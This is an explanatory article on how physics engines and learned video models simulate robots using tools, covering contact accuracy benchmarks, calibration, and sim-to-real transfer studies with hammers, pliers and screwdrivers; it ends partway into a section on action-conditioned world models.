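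Screw threads are rigid but hard to simulate because they are small and have complicated shapes. The common shortcut of enclosing an object in a convex shape fills in the grooves. A more detailed shape keeps them, but a thread with a spacing of 1 millimetre is only about 0.6 millimetres deep. With an overlap of 0.44 millimetres, as in the soft-contact example, two threads would sink most of the way into each other. They might then slip past one another under a load that real steel would hold easily.

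MuJoCo's documentation describes a way round this, which is to link two joints with a formula. If a bolt advances 1 millimetre for every turn, the engine can enforce that relation without calculating any contact between the threads. This is fast, and accurate while the bolt works properly. But the simulated bolt can't start crooked, jam on dirt or lose its thread, which are the problems a mechanic needs to recognise.

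When a ladle moves through soup, the two push on each other, so the engine has to solve the liquid and the solid together or exchange forces between them many times. Simulating thick soup also requires a law for *viscosity*, its resistance to flow, and simulating a drop that clings to the lip of a jug requires surface tension. Many robot simulators leave out the liquid and calculate only the drag on a solid moving through it, which is enough to teach a robot to swim but not to pour.

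### How fast the engines run

Simple simulations of hands now take very little computing time on graphics processors. In 2018 OpenAI trained a simulated Shadow Hand to turn a cube, using 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors for 30 hours. Training in the Isaac Gym simulator later achieved the same result in under an hour on one graphics processor. Abuelsamen collected the speeds that developers have reported for their simulators, and the table gives some of them.

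| Simulator | Scene | Hardware | Speed | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 16,384 Shadow Hands | One A100 | 150,000 environment steps per second | Physics, observations and rewards |
| Isaac Lab | 16,384 copies of a grasping task trained with privileged state | Eight RTX Pro 6000s | Over 900,000 frames per second | Physics and learning |
| ManiSkill3 | Robots making random movements, with colour and depth images | One RTX 4090 | Over 30,000 frames per second | Physics and images, but no rewards |

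Isaac Gym's speed comes from simulating thousands of hands at once on the processor. At 60 environment steps per simulated second, its figure amounts to 2,500 times real time across all the hands together, but each hand moves at only about a sixth of real speed. The figures for the different simulators don't show which is fastest, since they measure different tasks on different hardware.

Two newer engines combine several of the methods described above. Genesis has solvers for rigid bodies, finite elements, material points, position-based objects and particle-based liquids. Claims of very high speeds circulate for Genesis, but Abuelsamen found no speed figure in its introductory documentation. Newton lets users choose among solvers, including MuJoCo Warp, the exact solver Kamino, and position-based methods. Its speed and errors depend on that choice, so a reader can't tell from the engine's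 name what physics an experiment used. Isaac Lab can run on either PhysX or Newton.

Contact slows these systems down. In MuJoCo Playground, training a hand to turn an object runs about six times slower than training a simple gripper to push one. The environments use different settings, so contact may not account for the whole difference. Playground's earlier GPU version of MuJoCo also has to allocate computation for every contact that might occur, even if most of the objects aren't touching. If a developer wants an agent to rummage through a toolbox, every step of the simulation therefore needs enough computation for the most crowded moment.

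MuJoCo divides a scene into groups of objects so that no group can affect another through contact, and it can solve each group separately. Crowding also adds computation by merging these groups. Ten tools spread across a bench form ten small problems, but in a heap they form one large problem because a push on any of them may move the rest.

Deformable objects take even more computation because the engine has to track many points in each one. A sponge 10 centimetres on each side, divided every 5 millimetres, has 9,261 points with three coordinates each. The engine has to update 27,783 coordinates, compared with six for a rigid block. Running 16,384 copies, as in the Isaac Gym example, would mean tracking 455 million coordinates. Halving the spacing would multiply the number of points by about eight. With the simplest finite element method, it would also require time steps half as long, so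 the total work would be about 16 times as much.

Rendering realistic images takes computation beyond the physics. Zheng and colleagues' renderer traces the paths of light rays to render shadows and transparent objects accurately. It draws 24 small images a second on a single RTX 5090, not counting the time spent on physics. ManiSkill3 produces over a thousand times as many with simpler graphics. A policy that relies on cameras may therefore train slowly even when the physics is fast.

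Developers can use computing power for shorter time steps, stiffer contacts, finer materials or better images, but they often don't report enough to show what they gained. Abuelsamen found that only two of the surveyed engines had papers giving any figure for how far objects sink into each other. None of the 113 papers on robot hands reported this figure for a fingertip pressing on a grasped object.

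## How closely physics engines match measured motion

An engine can keep overlaps between objects tiny and still move the objects wrongly. To check its motion, researchers have to stage an event in a laboratory, record it, and rebuild it in the simulator. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22 families of simple experiments, with about 1,560 recorded trials.

### Twenty-two experiments and three engines

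Eight of the families use rigid objects, such as a cube sliding down a plank, a bouncing ball or a row of hanging metal balls. One winds a rope, six move or stretch cloth, and seven deform foam or rubber. Sixteen infrared cameras tracked reflective markers to within a millimetre, 180 times a second. The team repeated each test 20 times.

They also measured the materials, so that they could enter real values into the engines. For friction, they let a block slide down a slope at an angle θ and recorded its acceleration a:

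μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

A wooden cube sliding down a 30-degree plank accelerated at 2.58 metres per second squared, which gives a friction coefficient of 0.27. The researchers measured bounciness by colliding objects on a nearly frictionless air rail, and used instruments to test the stiffness of the cloth and foam.

Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 14 of the families in Genesis, Newton and Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. For rigid objects, Isaac Sim used PhysX and Newton used MuJoCo's solver. The team left all settings at their defaults except the measured properties. Some measurements had no exact counterpart in the software. For example, Genesis's cloth model has no separate input for resistance to shear.

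For a rigid object, the error is the typical distance between its simulated position and the average real position at the same moment:

E = √( average over time of distance² )

For cloth, the same formula compares the curvature at each marker, and for foam it compares the areas of the triangles between neighbouring markers. Real trials also differ from one another, so the researchers divided by that ordinary variation:

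score = E of the simulation / average E of the real trials

A score of 1 means the simulation strayed from the average real motion as far as a typical real trial did. The real bouncing balls strayed by 5.3 millimetres and the simulated ball in Isaac Sim strayed by 83 millimetres, so Isaac Sim scored 15.6.

| Test | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
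| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Plastic tetrahedron hitting a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Plastic wedge falling into a groove | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Satin, stretched | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin, sagging | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Satin, flung | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam, stretched | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Soft foam, sheared | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
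| Soft foam, twisted | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |
| Soft foam, bent | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

Isaac Sim and Newton reproduced a pendulum's period to within about 10%, but in Genesis the period was two and a half times too long. The pendulum in Genesis also gained 4% in energy, which a real pendulum can't do by itself.

The last test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which the first swings into the rest and the last flies out. The real cradle passed on 93% of the momentum. Isaac Sim passed on 20% as much as the real cradle and Newton 26%, while Genesis produced no usable result. The real balls also hung still for up to 0.38 seconds between collisions, but the simulated ones never came to rest.

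### Reading the good scores

No engine was best throughout, and some of the good scores depend on which version of a test appears in the main results. The full results cover nine versions of the slope test, with three materials and three slopes, and the best engine scored below 1 in eight of them. In the turntable test, the best engine scored below 1 in only three of the nine versions and between 1.1 and 2.9 in the other six.

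The score for stretched satin is more misleading. On the five other fabrics, even the best engine scored between 5.7 and 16. The simulation errors for rayon and nylon were about as large as for satin, but the real satin trials varied eight or nine times as much. Dividing by this larger variation lowers the score, so an imprecise experiment can make an engine look accurate.

### Likely causes of the errors

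Wang and colleagues identify which kinds of motion went wrong but don't test why. For impacts, the time step is a plausible cause. They ran rigid objects and cloth at 180 steps per second, or 5.6 milliseconds per step. By a standard formula for colliding spheres, steel balls the size of those in the cradle touch for roughly 0.05 milliseconds, about a hundredth of one step. In the real cradle, the impact passes from ball to ball. A solver that handles the whole row in one step may instead set the five equal balls moving together, each with a fifth of the momentum, which is close to what the two engines produced.

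The input may also have been wrong. When the same team described the cradle to video-generating models, which they tested on some of the same experiments, they gave the balls a bounciness of 0.20. If e is the bounciness, each collision between equal balls passes on (1 + e)/2 of the speed, so four collisions in a row pass on

((1 + e)/2)⁴

The measured transfer of 93% requires a bounciness of about 0.96, while a bounciness of 0.20 would give 13%. If the engines also used 0.20, their poor transfer would mostly match what correct physics predicts for such balls. The cradle is therefore weaker evidence against the engines than the bouncing ball is.

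Part of the ball's error was in timing. With a measure that allows for timing differences, Isaac Sim's ball was off by about 24 millimetres instead of 83, while the other two engines were still off by more than 60. Soft contact may contribute to the error, since it spreads an impact over time and can return the wrong amount of energy. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), which proposes a rival simulator, describes a pushed block in MuJoCo that repeatedly sank into the ground and gained energy it should not have had.

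Newton's sliding errors look like the creep that makes a simulated pen slip through the fingers. In the three slope tests where the real cube hardly moved, Newton's cube strayed by 12 to 15 millimetres within a third of a second. *Simulation-Ready Cluttered Scene Estimation via Physics-aware Joint Shape and Pose Optimization* (2026) also reports gradual slippage with MuJoCo's default contact model. But Newton's cube moved several times faster than the half-centimetre per second calculated for the pen, so creep may not be the only cause.

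Longer time steps are less likely to explain the foam's errors, which were still large at 900 steps per second. The team used that rate because slower ones made the calculation diverge. They took the foam's stiffness from the first, straight part of its compression curve, so the value may not suit larger deformations. They also matched each real marker to a simulated point up to a centimetre away, which could distort the small triangles they compared. The results also depended on the solver. With a harder foam, Genesis scored 1.7 for stretching, while Isaac Sim and Newton scored about 11.

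### How much calibration helps

A developer who cares about one task can tune a physics engine to recordings of that task instead of relying on the default settings. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) did this in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, using 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the tosses in three engines, MuJoCo, Drake and Bullet.

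After tuning, the simulated cube's position was off by an average of 1.4 centimetres in Drake, 1.5 in Bullet and 2.5 in MuJoCo, and its orientation was off by 17 to 22 degrees. The engines reproduced landings with little rebound surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bounces. Sometimes the simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced, and came to rest on a different face.

Acosta and colleagues used time steps of about 0.7 milliseconds and found that shorter ones didn't improve any of the engines, so more computing power alone would not have fixed these errors. A tilt test had given a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best-fitting tuned values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. The tuned values were apparently compensating for faults elsewhere in each contact model, so they may not suit a different event.

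More recent studies report errors before and after calibration. In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026), Huang, Luo and colleagues tuned MuJoCo on three recordings of one cube hitting another, then tested it on 14 more. In *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025), Xu, Heiden and colleagues replaced the part of NVIDIA's Warp simulator that computes motion and contact with a neural network. They trained the network on simulated tosses, adjusted it using real tosses from the acrylic cube recordings, and tested it on 85 other real tosses.

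In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to tool use by recording a two-armed robot handling five objects, including a kettle, a sponge and a whiteboard pen, and replaying the same commands in simulation. They then adjusted properties such as friction and contact softness, and in some cases the object's shape, to make the simulated object match the real one more closely.

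| Test | Source | Error before | Error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding cubes, MuJoCo | Huang and colleagues | 1.14 (position and angle combined) | 0.73 | −36% |
| Tossed cube, Warp | Xu and colleagues | 36 mm | 18 mm | −50% |
| Kettle, MuJoCo | Yang and colleagues | 39.6 mm | 25.2 mm | −36% |
| Sponge, MuJoCo | Yang and colleagues | 35.0 mm | 20.8 mm | −40% |
| Gum box, MuJoCo | Yang and colleagues | 12.8 mm | 12.2 mm | −4% |

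Where calibration worked well, it reduced the error by between a third and a half, though often a centimetre or two remained. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement for the kettle, sponge and gum box, because Yang and colleagues had only one real recording of each and used part of it for calibration. For the pen, their adjustments slightly increased the error in MuJoCo, so the team rejected those changes.

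Values calibrated for one engine may also fail in another, so a developer can't measure an object once and use the same contact settings everywhere. When Yang and colleagues moved the sponge settings that had worked in MuJoCo to PhysX, the error rose from 25.5 to 525 millimetres and the robot failed to lift the sponge. The pen and a shuttlecock rolled away before the gripper had closed. Adjusting the contact settings for PhysX fixed the sponge simulation, but the pen and shuttlecock needed strong artificial damping against rotation.

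*Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) argues that correcting a few parameters is not enough for tasks with a lot of contact. The tuned cube simulations support this, since some error remained even with the best settings anyone found. Learned corrections, such as the network in Xu and colleagues' study, may reduce the error further, but they need recordings of the real event. That network's 18-millimetre error was no smaller than the one Acosta and colleagues had reported for Drake after tuning, although the two studies tested on different sets of tosses.

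### Wrong paths and right outcomes

A simulated object can follow the wrong path and still end up where it should. Yang and colleagues compared task results on real robots and in simulation, using policies trained on real robot data for tasks such as sorting objects, stacking and handling towels. They scored each policy from 0 to 1 based on the stages it completed. Across 22 combinations of robot and task, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by 0.04 on average.

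Calibration hardly affected this agreement. In the 14 combinations scored both before and after calibration, the correlation rose from 0.95 to 0.97 and the average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.044. One likely reason is that a policy keeps receiving observations of the scene. If the gum box is a centimetre out of place, the robot can reach for its new position, whereas a replay of recorded commands cannot adjust. The tasks may also have tolerated small errors, since a centimetre matters little when dropping a box into a tray, though it would keep a key from entering a lock.

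Wang and colleagues measured only motion, so their scores can't show which tasks an engine would support. Their experiments also included no robot using a tool, no cutting and no liquids.

### What this means for particular tools

Raking, sweeping a block with a stick and pulling something closer with a hook mainly involve rigid objects sliding. Judging by the slope and turntable tests, a well-chosen engine should simulate these fairly accurately. Carrying a kettle by its handle is a little harder to model, and even the calibrated simulation was off by 2.5 centimetres. It also treated the kettle and its water as one solid object, so it couldn't reproduce sloshing.

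Physics engines may simulate some kinds of hammering accurately and others poorly. A nail going into soft wood absorbs most of the blow, and the engines that Acosta and colleagues tuned accurately reproduced landings with little rebound. With short enough time steps, a simulated hammer may therefore drive a nail about as far as a real one. A steel hammer striking a steel chisel is closer to the bouncing ball and the cradle, because the tool rebounds and has to pass the blow on to something else. Cracking a nut adds another problem because the engine must also simulate the shell breaking.

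Physics engines tend to simulate soft tools inaccurately. A sponge works by being squashed and sheared. Wang and colleagues report no engine results for squashing, but when soft foam was sheared, even the best engine's error was about 15 times the ordinary variation. Yang and colleagues simulated a sponge as a rigid box with soft contact, which was enough for picking it up and putting it down but couldn't show how it would wipe a curved plate. Similarly, an engine that simulates a slowly stretched rag tolerably well may be badly wrong when somebody shakes the rag out.

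The comparisons above include no measurements for tools that remove material. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes a toolkit in which users adjust contact and material settings until the simulation looks like the real task. To simulate surface processing such as sanding, users can add Preston's equation, which makes the rate of wear proportional to pressure times sliding speed. Any error in the contact force then makes the amount of material removed wrong too. The equation also needs a constant that depends on both the abrasive and the surface, so a constant tuned for sandpaper on pine may remove the wrong amount of oak.

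## How tool skills learned in simulation reach real robots

Policies trained in physics engines can work on real robots, even though the engines often misplace objects by a centimetre or two. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the results of the same actions in simulation and in reality. Roboticists can train a policy to tolerate this gap, correct the policy afterwards with data from a real robot, or both.

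### Training a policy to tolerate a wrong simulator

Suppose a robot holds a 0.5 kg hammer between two fingers. Friction has to support its weight of 4.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 4.9/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is always 0.5 in training, 5 newtons is enough, and a reward that penalises effort gives the policy no reason to press harder. If the real handle is slightly more slippery, the hammer will slide out of the robot's hand.

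**Domain randomization** guards against this by varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training. Let ξ stand for one choice of settings, such as a friction coefficient and a mass, and let V(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π with those settings. Training then maximises

average over ξ of V(π, ξ)

instead of the reward for a single ξ. If μ varies from 0.25 to 0.75, a finger may need up to 9.8 newtons, so the policy learns to grip about twice as hard. The developer doesn't have to know the real friction, as long as the range includes it.

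Choosing the ranges is difficult because a very wide range can make the task too hard to learn. An automatic version starts with narrow ranges and widens them whenever the policy succeeds often enough (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, *EigenDEXplore*, 2026). In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary randomization on a tool-use task succeeded in 57.8% of simulated attempts but only 28.4% of real ones. Automatic randomization raised real success to 38.2%, although simulated success fell slightly to 56.2%. The paper's own method, which uses a pretrained AI model to adjust the randomization and also adds more sensing, reached 77.2% in simulation and 67.8% in reality.

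Randomization only varies what the simulator already contains. For example, changing the friction of a simulated smooth bolt doesn't give it a thread.

Developers also use privileged state, exact data like the hide-and-seek agents received. They can train a *teacher* policy that receives a tool's mass, friction and position, then train a *student* policy to copy the teacher's actions using only measurements available on the robot. Alternatively, they can give this data to a *critic*, a separate network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

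A student can partly make up for the missing information with memory. If a finger lags behind its commands after lifting a tool, the tool is probably heavy. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, trained a student to minimise

‖a − â‖² + ‖z − ẑ‖²

Here a is the teacher's action and â is the student's. The teacher condenses the hidden properties into a list of numbers z, and the student computes an estimate ẑ of that list from joint movements over the last 30 control steps (1.5 seconds). The student can therefore adjust to a tool without being given its weight.

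OpenAI's robot hand was an early success for randomization and memory. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a policy with memory learned to turn an object in the hand's fingers by training in many simulations at once. On the real hand, a neural network estimated the object's pose from three cameras, while a motion-capture system located the fingertips. OpenAI extended the approach to a Rubik's Cube in 2019. In *MANA* (2026), Yin, Shi and colleagues call that work seminal but point out that it relied on designs specific to the cube.

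### Practising with invented tools

*SimToolReal*, which researchers at Stanford and Cornell released in February 2026, covers a much wider range of objects. They trained one policy to control a robot arm and a five-fingered hand, with 29 controllable joints in total, then tested it on real tools it had never handled.

Each simulated tool has a handle with a head fixed across one end. Both parts are boxes or capsules of random size and density.

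| Part | Length | Width or diameter | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 5–30 cm | 1–4 cm | 300–600 kg/m³ |
| Head | 1–15 cm | 0.5–12 cm | 300–2,000 kg/m³ |

Even the densest head is only about a quarter as dense as steel, but a large one can weigh over 4 kilograms. The simple shapes keep the contact calculations fast and stable.

At the start of each episode, the program drops a random tool onto a table. The robot must pick it up and move it to a random *pose*, meaning a position and an orientation. Once the tool arrives, the program chooses another pose up to 10 centimetres and 90 degrees away. An episode lasts at most ten seconds and ends early if the robot drops the tool. The team ran 24,576 copies of this scene at once in Isaac Gym.

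The reward has three parts. One penalises fast joint movements, another rewards the robot for approaching and lifting the tool, and the third applies once the tool is in the air:

r_goal = 200 × max(d* − d, 0) + 1,000 × [d < ε]

Here d is the tool's current distance from the goal in metres, d* is the smallest distance so far, and ε is a tolerance of 1 centimetre. The square bracket equals 1 when the tool is within the tolerance and 0 otherwise. To measure d, the program compares four points on the tool with where they should be and takes the largest error, so a tool in the right place at the wrong angle doesn't count as reaching the goal. Holding the tool still near the goal earns nothing, while bringing it 10 centimetres closer earns 20 points in total and reaching the goal earns another 1,000.

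The scene contains nothing for the tool to act on, so the program pushes and twists the tool at random to prepare the policy for contact with other objects. The forces are on the scale of 5 newtons and the torques 0.5 newton-metres, which is the twist from a 5-newton push 10 centimetres from the grip. A loose grasp would fail under these pushes, so the policy learns to hold the tool firmly.

The program also adds errors of about 1 centimetre and 5 degrees to the tool's pose and delays it by up to a sixth of a second, because real camera tracking is slow and imprecise. The policy receives this pose, the goal, the robot's joint positions and a rough box around the handle. It has to infer the tool's weight and balance from memory. The critic receives exact, undelayed information. In a comparison where it didn't, the policy learned much less.

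### 120 trials with real tools

A person shows the robot a real task by performing it once in front of a depth camera. Software reconstructs the tool's shape and tracks its pose, and a user marks the handle with a few clicks. The software keeps three poses per second, and the robot must move the tool to each one in order.

The researchers tested 24 tasks with 12 tools in six categories, and made five attempts at each task. They scored each attempt by *task progress*, the percentage of demonstrated poses that the tool reached to within 2 centimetres. The table groups the 120 scores by category.

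| Category | Average progress | Attempts that reached every pose |
|---|---|---|
| Erasers | 100% | 20/20 |
| Hammers | 89% | 13/20 |
| Markers | 79% | 14/20 |
| Spatulas | 76% | 9/20 |
| Brushes | 74% | 10/20 |
| Screwdrivers | 58% | 4/20 |
| All | 79% | 70/120 |

Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, warns that progress scores are more lenient than success counts. In these trials, the policy averaged 79% progress but completed only 58% of attempts. That is still impressive given that it was trained only on boxes and capsules. In simulation, it also matched specialist policies trained on one tool and one motion, which did much worse when either changed.

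Turning the tool within the hand was important. When a brush lay sideways and needed a quarter turn before sweeping, the policy averaged 82.7% progress. A comparison method that kept its grasp fixed reached only 10.8%, because the arm hit the table while trying to turn the brush.

Losing track of the tool's pose caused 43.7% of the failures. The hand often hid small tools from the camera, and the software had trouble with symmetrical handles and with dark bristles on a dark surface. The robot dropped the tool in another 34.5% of failures, most often a heavy one such as a 331-gram mallet. In 18.2% it couldn't finish turning the tool in its hand, and in 3.6% it never grasped the tool. More accurate simulated physics might reduce the drops and incomplete turns, but it wouldn't help the robot track a tool the camera can't see.

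Later work suggests that the training method also limited the robot's performance. Reinforcement learning normally explores by moving each joint at random, so the fingers rarely all close at once. Gupta and colleagues added random movements in which the joints move together as they do in human hands. They kept SimToolReal's basic training task and did not use a more accurate physics engine, yet average progress on four real tasks rose from 33% to 82%. The new study let the fingers spread more widely, which made the search harder, so the 33% is not the original policy's score.

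### Moving a hammer and driving a nail

Task progress depends only on where the tool goes. In the hammer task, the robot has to swing at a nail three times, but the score doesn't include how far the nail moves. Sweeping earns full marks if the brush follows the demonstrated path, regardless of where the paper balls end up. The screwdriver task has no screw, so the tool turns in free space. *SimToolReal*, in the version published in July 2026, states that the tests don't evaluate "functional task completion" and that the method doesn't guarantee it, especially when large forces are involved.

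The difference may be small for an eraser, since moving it along the right path with some pressure usually removes the ink, but it is large for a hammer. The claw hammer in the trials was a 3D-printed model weighing 36 grams. At 5 metres per second it would carry 0.45 joules, enough to push a nail 0.18 millimetres into wood that resists with 2,500 newtons. At the same speed, the half-kilogram hammer in the earlier example would drive the nail 2.5 millimetres.

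Speed matters even more than mass, because halving the speed cuts the energy of the blow to a quarter. But the robot moves on to the next pose only after reaching the current one, however long that takes, so a slow swing that only taps the nail scores as well as a fast one. The policy also gets no information about the nail. If the hammer misses, the robot continues along the path, because the list of goals stays fixed during an attempt.

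The training simulation would have needed major changes to teach hammering. It advances in steps of 8.3 milliseconds, the step size at which the nail in the earlier calculation didn't move. Its random pushes of around 5 newtons are hundreds of times weaker than a hammer blow. SimToolReal avoided these problems by treating tool use as moving a rigid object, which physics engines handle comparatively well, so the simulator never had to calculate what the tool does to anything else.

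This approach has other limits. It assumes that a tool has a distinct place to hold, which suits a hammer better than a plate or a cutting board. It also assumes that the tool is rigid, so a single pose describes it completely. That isn't true of scissors, which can be open or closed in the same position.

### Tools with moving parts

Pliers, tongs and syringes are harder to use because the fingers must hold the tool steady while moving one part against another. A push in the direction that closes the handles may make a finger slip, while a push straight into the surface may turn the whole tool in the hand.

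Yin and colleagues' system, Mana, learned to use tools like these entirely in simulation. Users spend less than a minute marking the important parts of a tool, such as the handles of pliers. A program then generates many possible grasps and plans how the hand should reach them. The system uses reinforcement learning for the short phases in which contact forces matter most. A student policy learns from the successful simulated attempts, and on the real robot it observes the tool through a single depth camera.

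To model the forces inside the tools, the researchers used a force gauge to measure the resistance of each tool's spring, then entered approximate values for the spring, mass and damping into the simulator. They also used time steps of 5 milliseconds and more rounds of the contact solver, because large forces on small parts easily push simulated surfaces into each other. During training they multiplied friction by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, varied the springs and the motors' responses, and pushed the tool at random. Policies trained with more varied grasps and stronger pushes did better on the real robot.

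They tested two tools of each type, with ten attempts per tool. They scored each phase separately and started it from a stable position.

| Tool | Grasp | Open | Close or press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongs | 16/20 | 16/20 | 15/20 |
| Pliers | 13/20 | 14/20 | 14/20 |
| Clothespins | 15/20 | 15/20 | 13/20 |
| Syringes | 12/20 | – | 12/20 |

After an hour of practice, a person controlling the same hand remotely never succeeded with the clothespins or syringes. The remote control system copied finger positions but couldn't specify how hard to press. Such limits are one reason to train in simulation, although some robot models learn mainly from real data.

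Yin and colleagues also tested four complete tasks, which goes further than SimToolReal's scores. The robot succeeded in 7, 5, 6 and 5 out of ten attempts. The policy controlled the fingers, but after it had lifted the tool, a person steered the wrist to line the tool up with its target, which could be a wire half a millimetre thick. Contact with other objects sometimes knocked the tool into a position the robot couldn't recover from. The training hadn't included these disturbances, and the researchers suspect that better simulation of force and contact would help.

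In *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools*, Atar, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher policy for each of five tools, applying random pushes that could build up in one direction. They then trained a student policy that received only finger positions and the command to open or close. The simulated tools had the right hinges but did not fully reproduce the friction and looseness of real ones, so the team relied on real data for the forces that were difficult to simulate.

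The researchers then ran the student on the real hand and kept fewer than 50 successful attempts. They used these to train a correction that also took in readings from touch sensors and the torque of each motor. For comparison, they trained another policy on real attempts but gave it neither kind of reading. The table shows success rates over about ten attempts per tool.

| Tool | Teacher in simulation | Student on the real hand | Real practice, no touch or torque | Correction with touch and torque |
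|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical clamp | 100% | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Pliers | 100% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Tongs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Laparoscopic tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stapler | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Perfect scores in simulation did not predict the policy's trouble with the clamp and the pliers on a real robot. Most of the improvement on these two tools came from real-world practice rather than touch sensing, though touch and torque data made the policy reliable and helped it resist disturbances.

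Mana's policy did better with pliers than Atar and colleagues' student policy, even though Mana's was trained only in simulation. Measuring the springs may have helped, but the studies used different hands and pliers, and Mana's policy also had a camera, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Atar and colleagues' task was easier in one respect, since the tool started in the hand. Their score also covers less than Mana's, which is for complete tasks. They counted a success if the tool stayed open or closed as commanded, whether or not it clamped or stapled anything.

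### Screws without threads

Hsieh and colleagues simplified the most difficult part of the physics by simulating a nut or screwdriver handle that turns on a hinge attached to a fixed base. The hinge has no thread, so the simulated nut never moves down the bolt, but the robot can still learn to turn an object, let go, reach back and turn it again. The team varied the object's mass, friction and size, and trained with privileged state.

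Transferred directly to a real hand, the screwdriver policy completed 41.6% of the required turns on average and never finished tightening a screw in ten attempts. Small slips added up until the screwdriver was badly tilted. The nut policy could turn a real nut but couldn't fasten it, because the arm had never learned to follow the nut downwards.

The researchers then used the simulated skill to collect real demonstrations. A person steered the robot's wrist with a virtual-reality controller and decided when the fingers should turn, while the trained policy moved the fingers. This produced 72 recordings of screwdriving and 100 of nut fastening, about five hours in total. The recordings included signals from 120 touch-sensing elements on each fingertip. The researchers trained a new policy to imitate these recordings and control both the arm and the hand.

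| Real task | Without touch or memory | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening a screw | 69.2% | 95.0% |
| Square nut | 63.8% | 97.5% |
| Triangular nut | 30.0% | 96.3% |
| Hexagonal nut | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Cross-shaped nut | 63.8% | 98.8% |

The figures are the average share of the required turns completed. The demonstrations didn't include hexagonal or cross-shaped nuts, so the policy had learned something more general than the two shapes it was shown. Policies without touch often lost alignment with the bolt, whereas those with touch could recover by adjusting the wrist or pressing down.

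Unlike SimToolReal, this study measured progress towards a real effect, a tightened screw or nut. But each attempt began with the nut on the bolt or the screwdriver in the screw, so the robot didn't have to start the thread, a delicate step where a mistake can ruin the thread. Pei also cautions that a robot can complete a task without handling the physics correctly. For example, a screw can be fully tightened but have a damaged head.

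A more recent method, from *ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026), needs less human control. A policy trained in simulation runs on a real hand while a person watches for fingers that go wrong. The person selects a finger, the controller makes it soft, and the person pushes it into place by hand while the policy keeps controlling the other fingers.

Copying the corrected finger position would not be enough, because it doesn't specify how hard to press. A robot finger behaves roughly like a spring that pulls each joint towards a target angle, so it presses on an object only if the target lies beyond the surface. The researchers therefore calculate each new target as

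target angle = measured angle + torque / stiffness

For example, a fingertip force of 2 newtons acting 5 centimetres from a joint produces a torque of 0.1 newton-metres. To produce that torque with a stiffness of 1 newton-metre per radian, the target angle must be 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, past the measured angle. A new policy then learns from these targets and from real readings of fingertip force.

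A few minutes of correction per object raised average progress towards a full turn of a screwdriver from 26.0% to 95.3% across three screwdrivers, and success at flipping a box or a phone in the hand from 14% to 86%. The robot had evidently learned most of the finger coordination it needed in simulation, and the errors left to correct were mainly in when and how hard individual fingers touched the object.

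### When a simulator can leave out the effect

The studies differ in what they simulated and in what they got from people or real measurements.

| Study | Simulated | Simplified or left out | From people or real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimToolReal* | Hand, table and rigid tools | Nails, ink and screws; random pushes instead | The tool's path, from a video |
| Yin and colleagues | Finger forces, tool joints and springs | The objects that tools act on | Spring measurements and wrist steering |
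| Atar and colleagues | Finger contacts and tool hinges | Some joint friction and looseness; the objects that tools act on | Starting grasp, touch and motor torque |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Fingers turning a nut or handle | Thread replaced by a hinge | Wrist movements and touch |

None of these simulators modelled how a tool changes another object. Mana's pliers still worked on real targets because a robot using pliers mainly has to position them and squeeze. If pliers are around a thin wire and the handles close with enough force, the jaws will cut it, so the developer can often leave the wire out of training. Driving a screw is harder because the robot has to keep the screwdriver aligned and pressed down as it turns, and Hsieh and colleagues needed real-world practice for that. For hammering, a developer would have to reward at least the speed and force of the blow.

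These shortcuts also require a person to know the tool's effect in advance. Someone chose the hammer and demonstrated the swing, or marked the handles of the pliers and lined them up with the wire. An agent practising in SimToolReal's simulation could learn to hold a stone firmly and move it anywhere, but it could not discover that the stone can drive tent pegs, because the simulation contains no pegs.

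## Learned video models used as simulators

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what an agent will observe next. It can replace a physics engine if it is *action-conditioned*, meaning that its predictions depend on both the agent's actions and past observations.

### How a world model predicts the next frames

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes such a model for a two-armed robot. Its developers trained it on thousands of hours of real recordings in which a person steered the robot remotely or a policy controlled it. The recordings pair the robot's actions with video from cameras on its head and both wrists, and include failures as well as successes.

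Each action consists of 14 numbers, seven for each arm. Three give the gripper's position, three its orientation, and one how far it is open. The program draws this information onto each camera view as coloured circles and lines, which show where the grippers should be. The network then predicts a *chunk*, or short run of frames:

next chunk = S(x₀, m, A)

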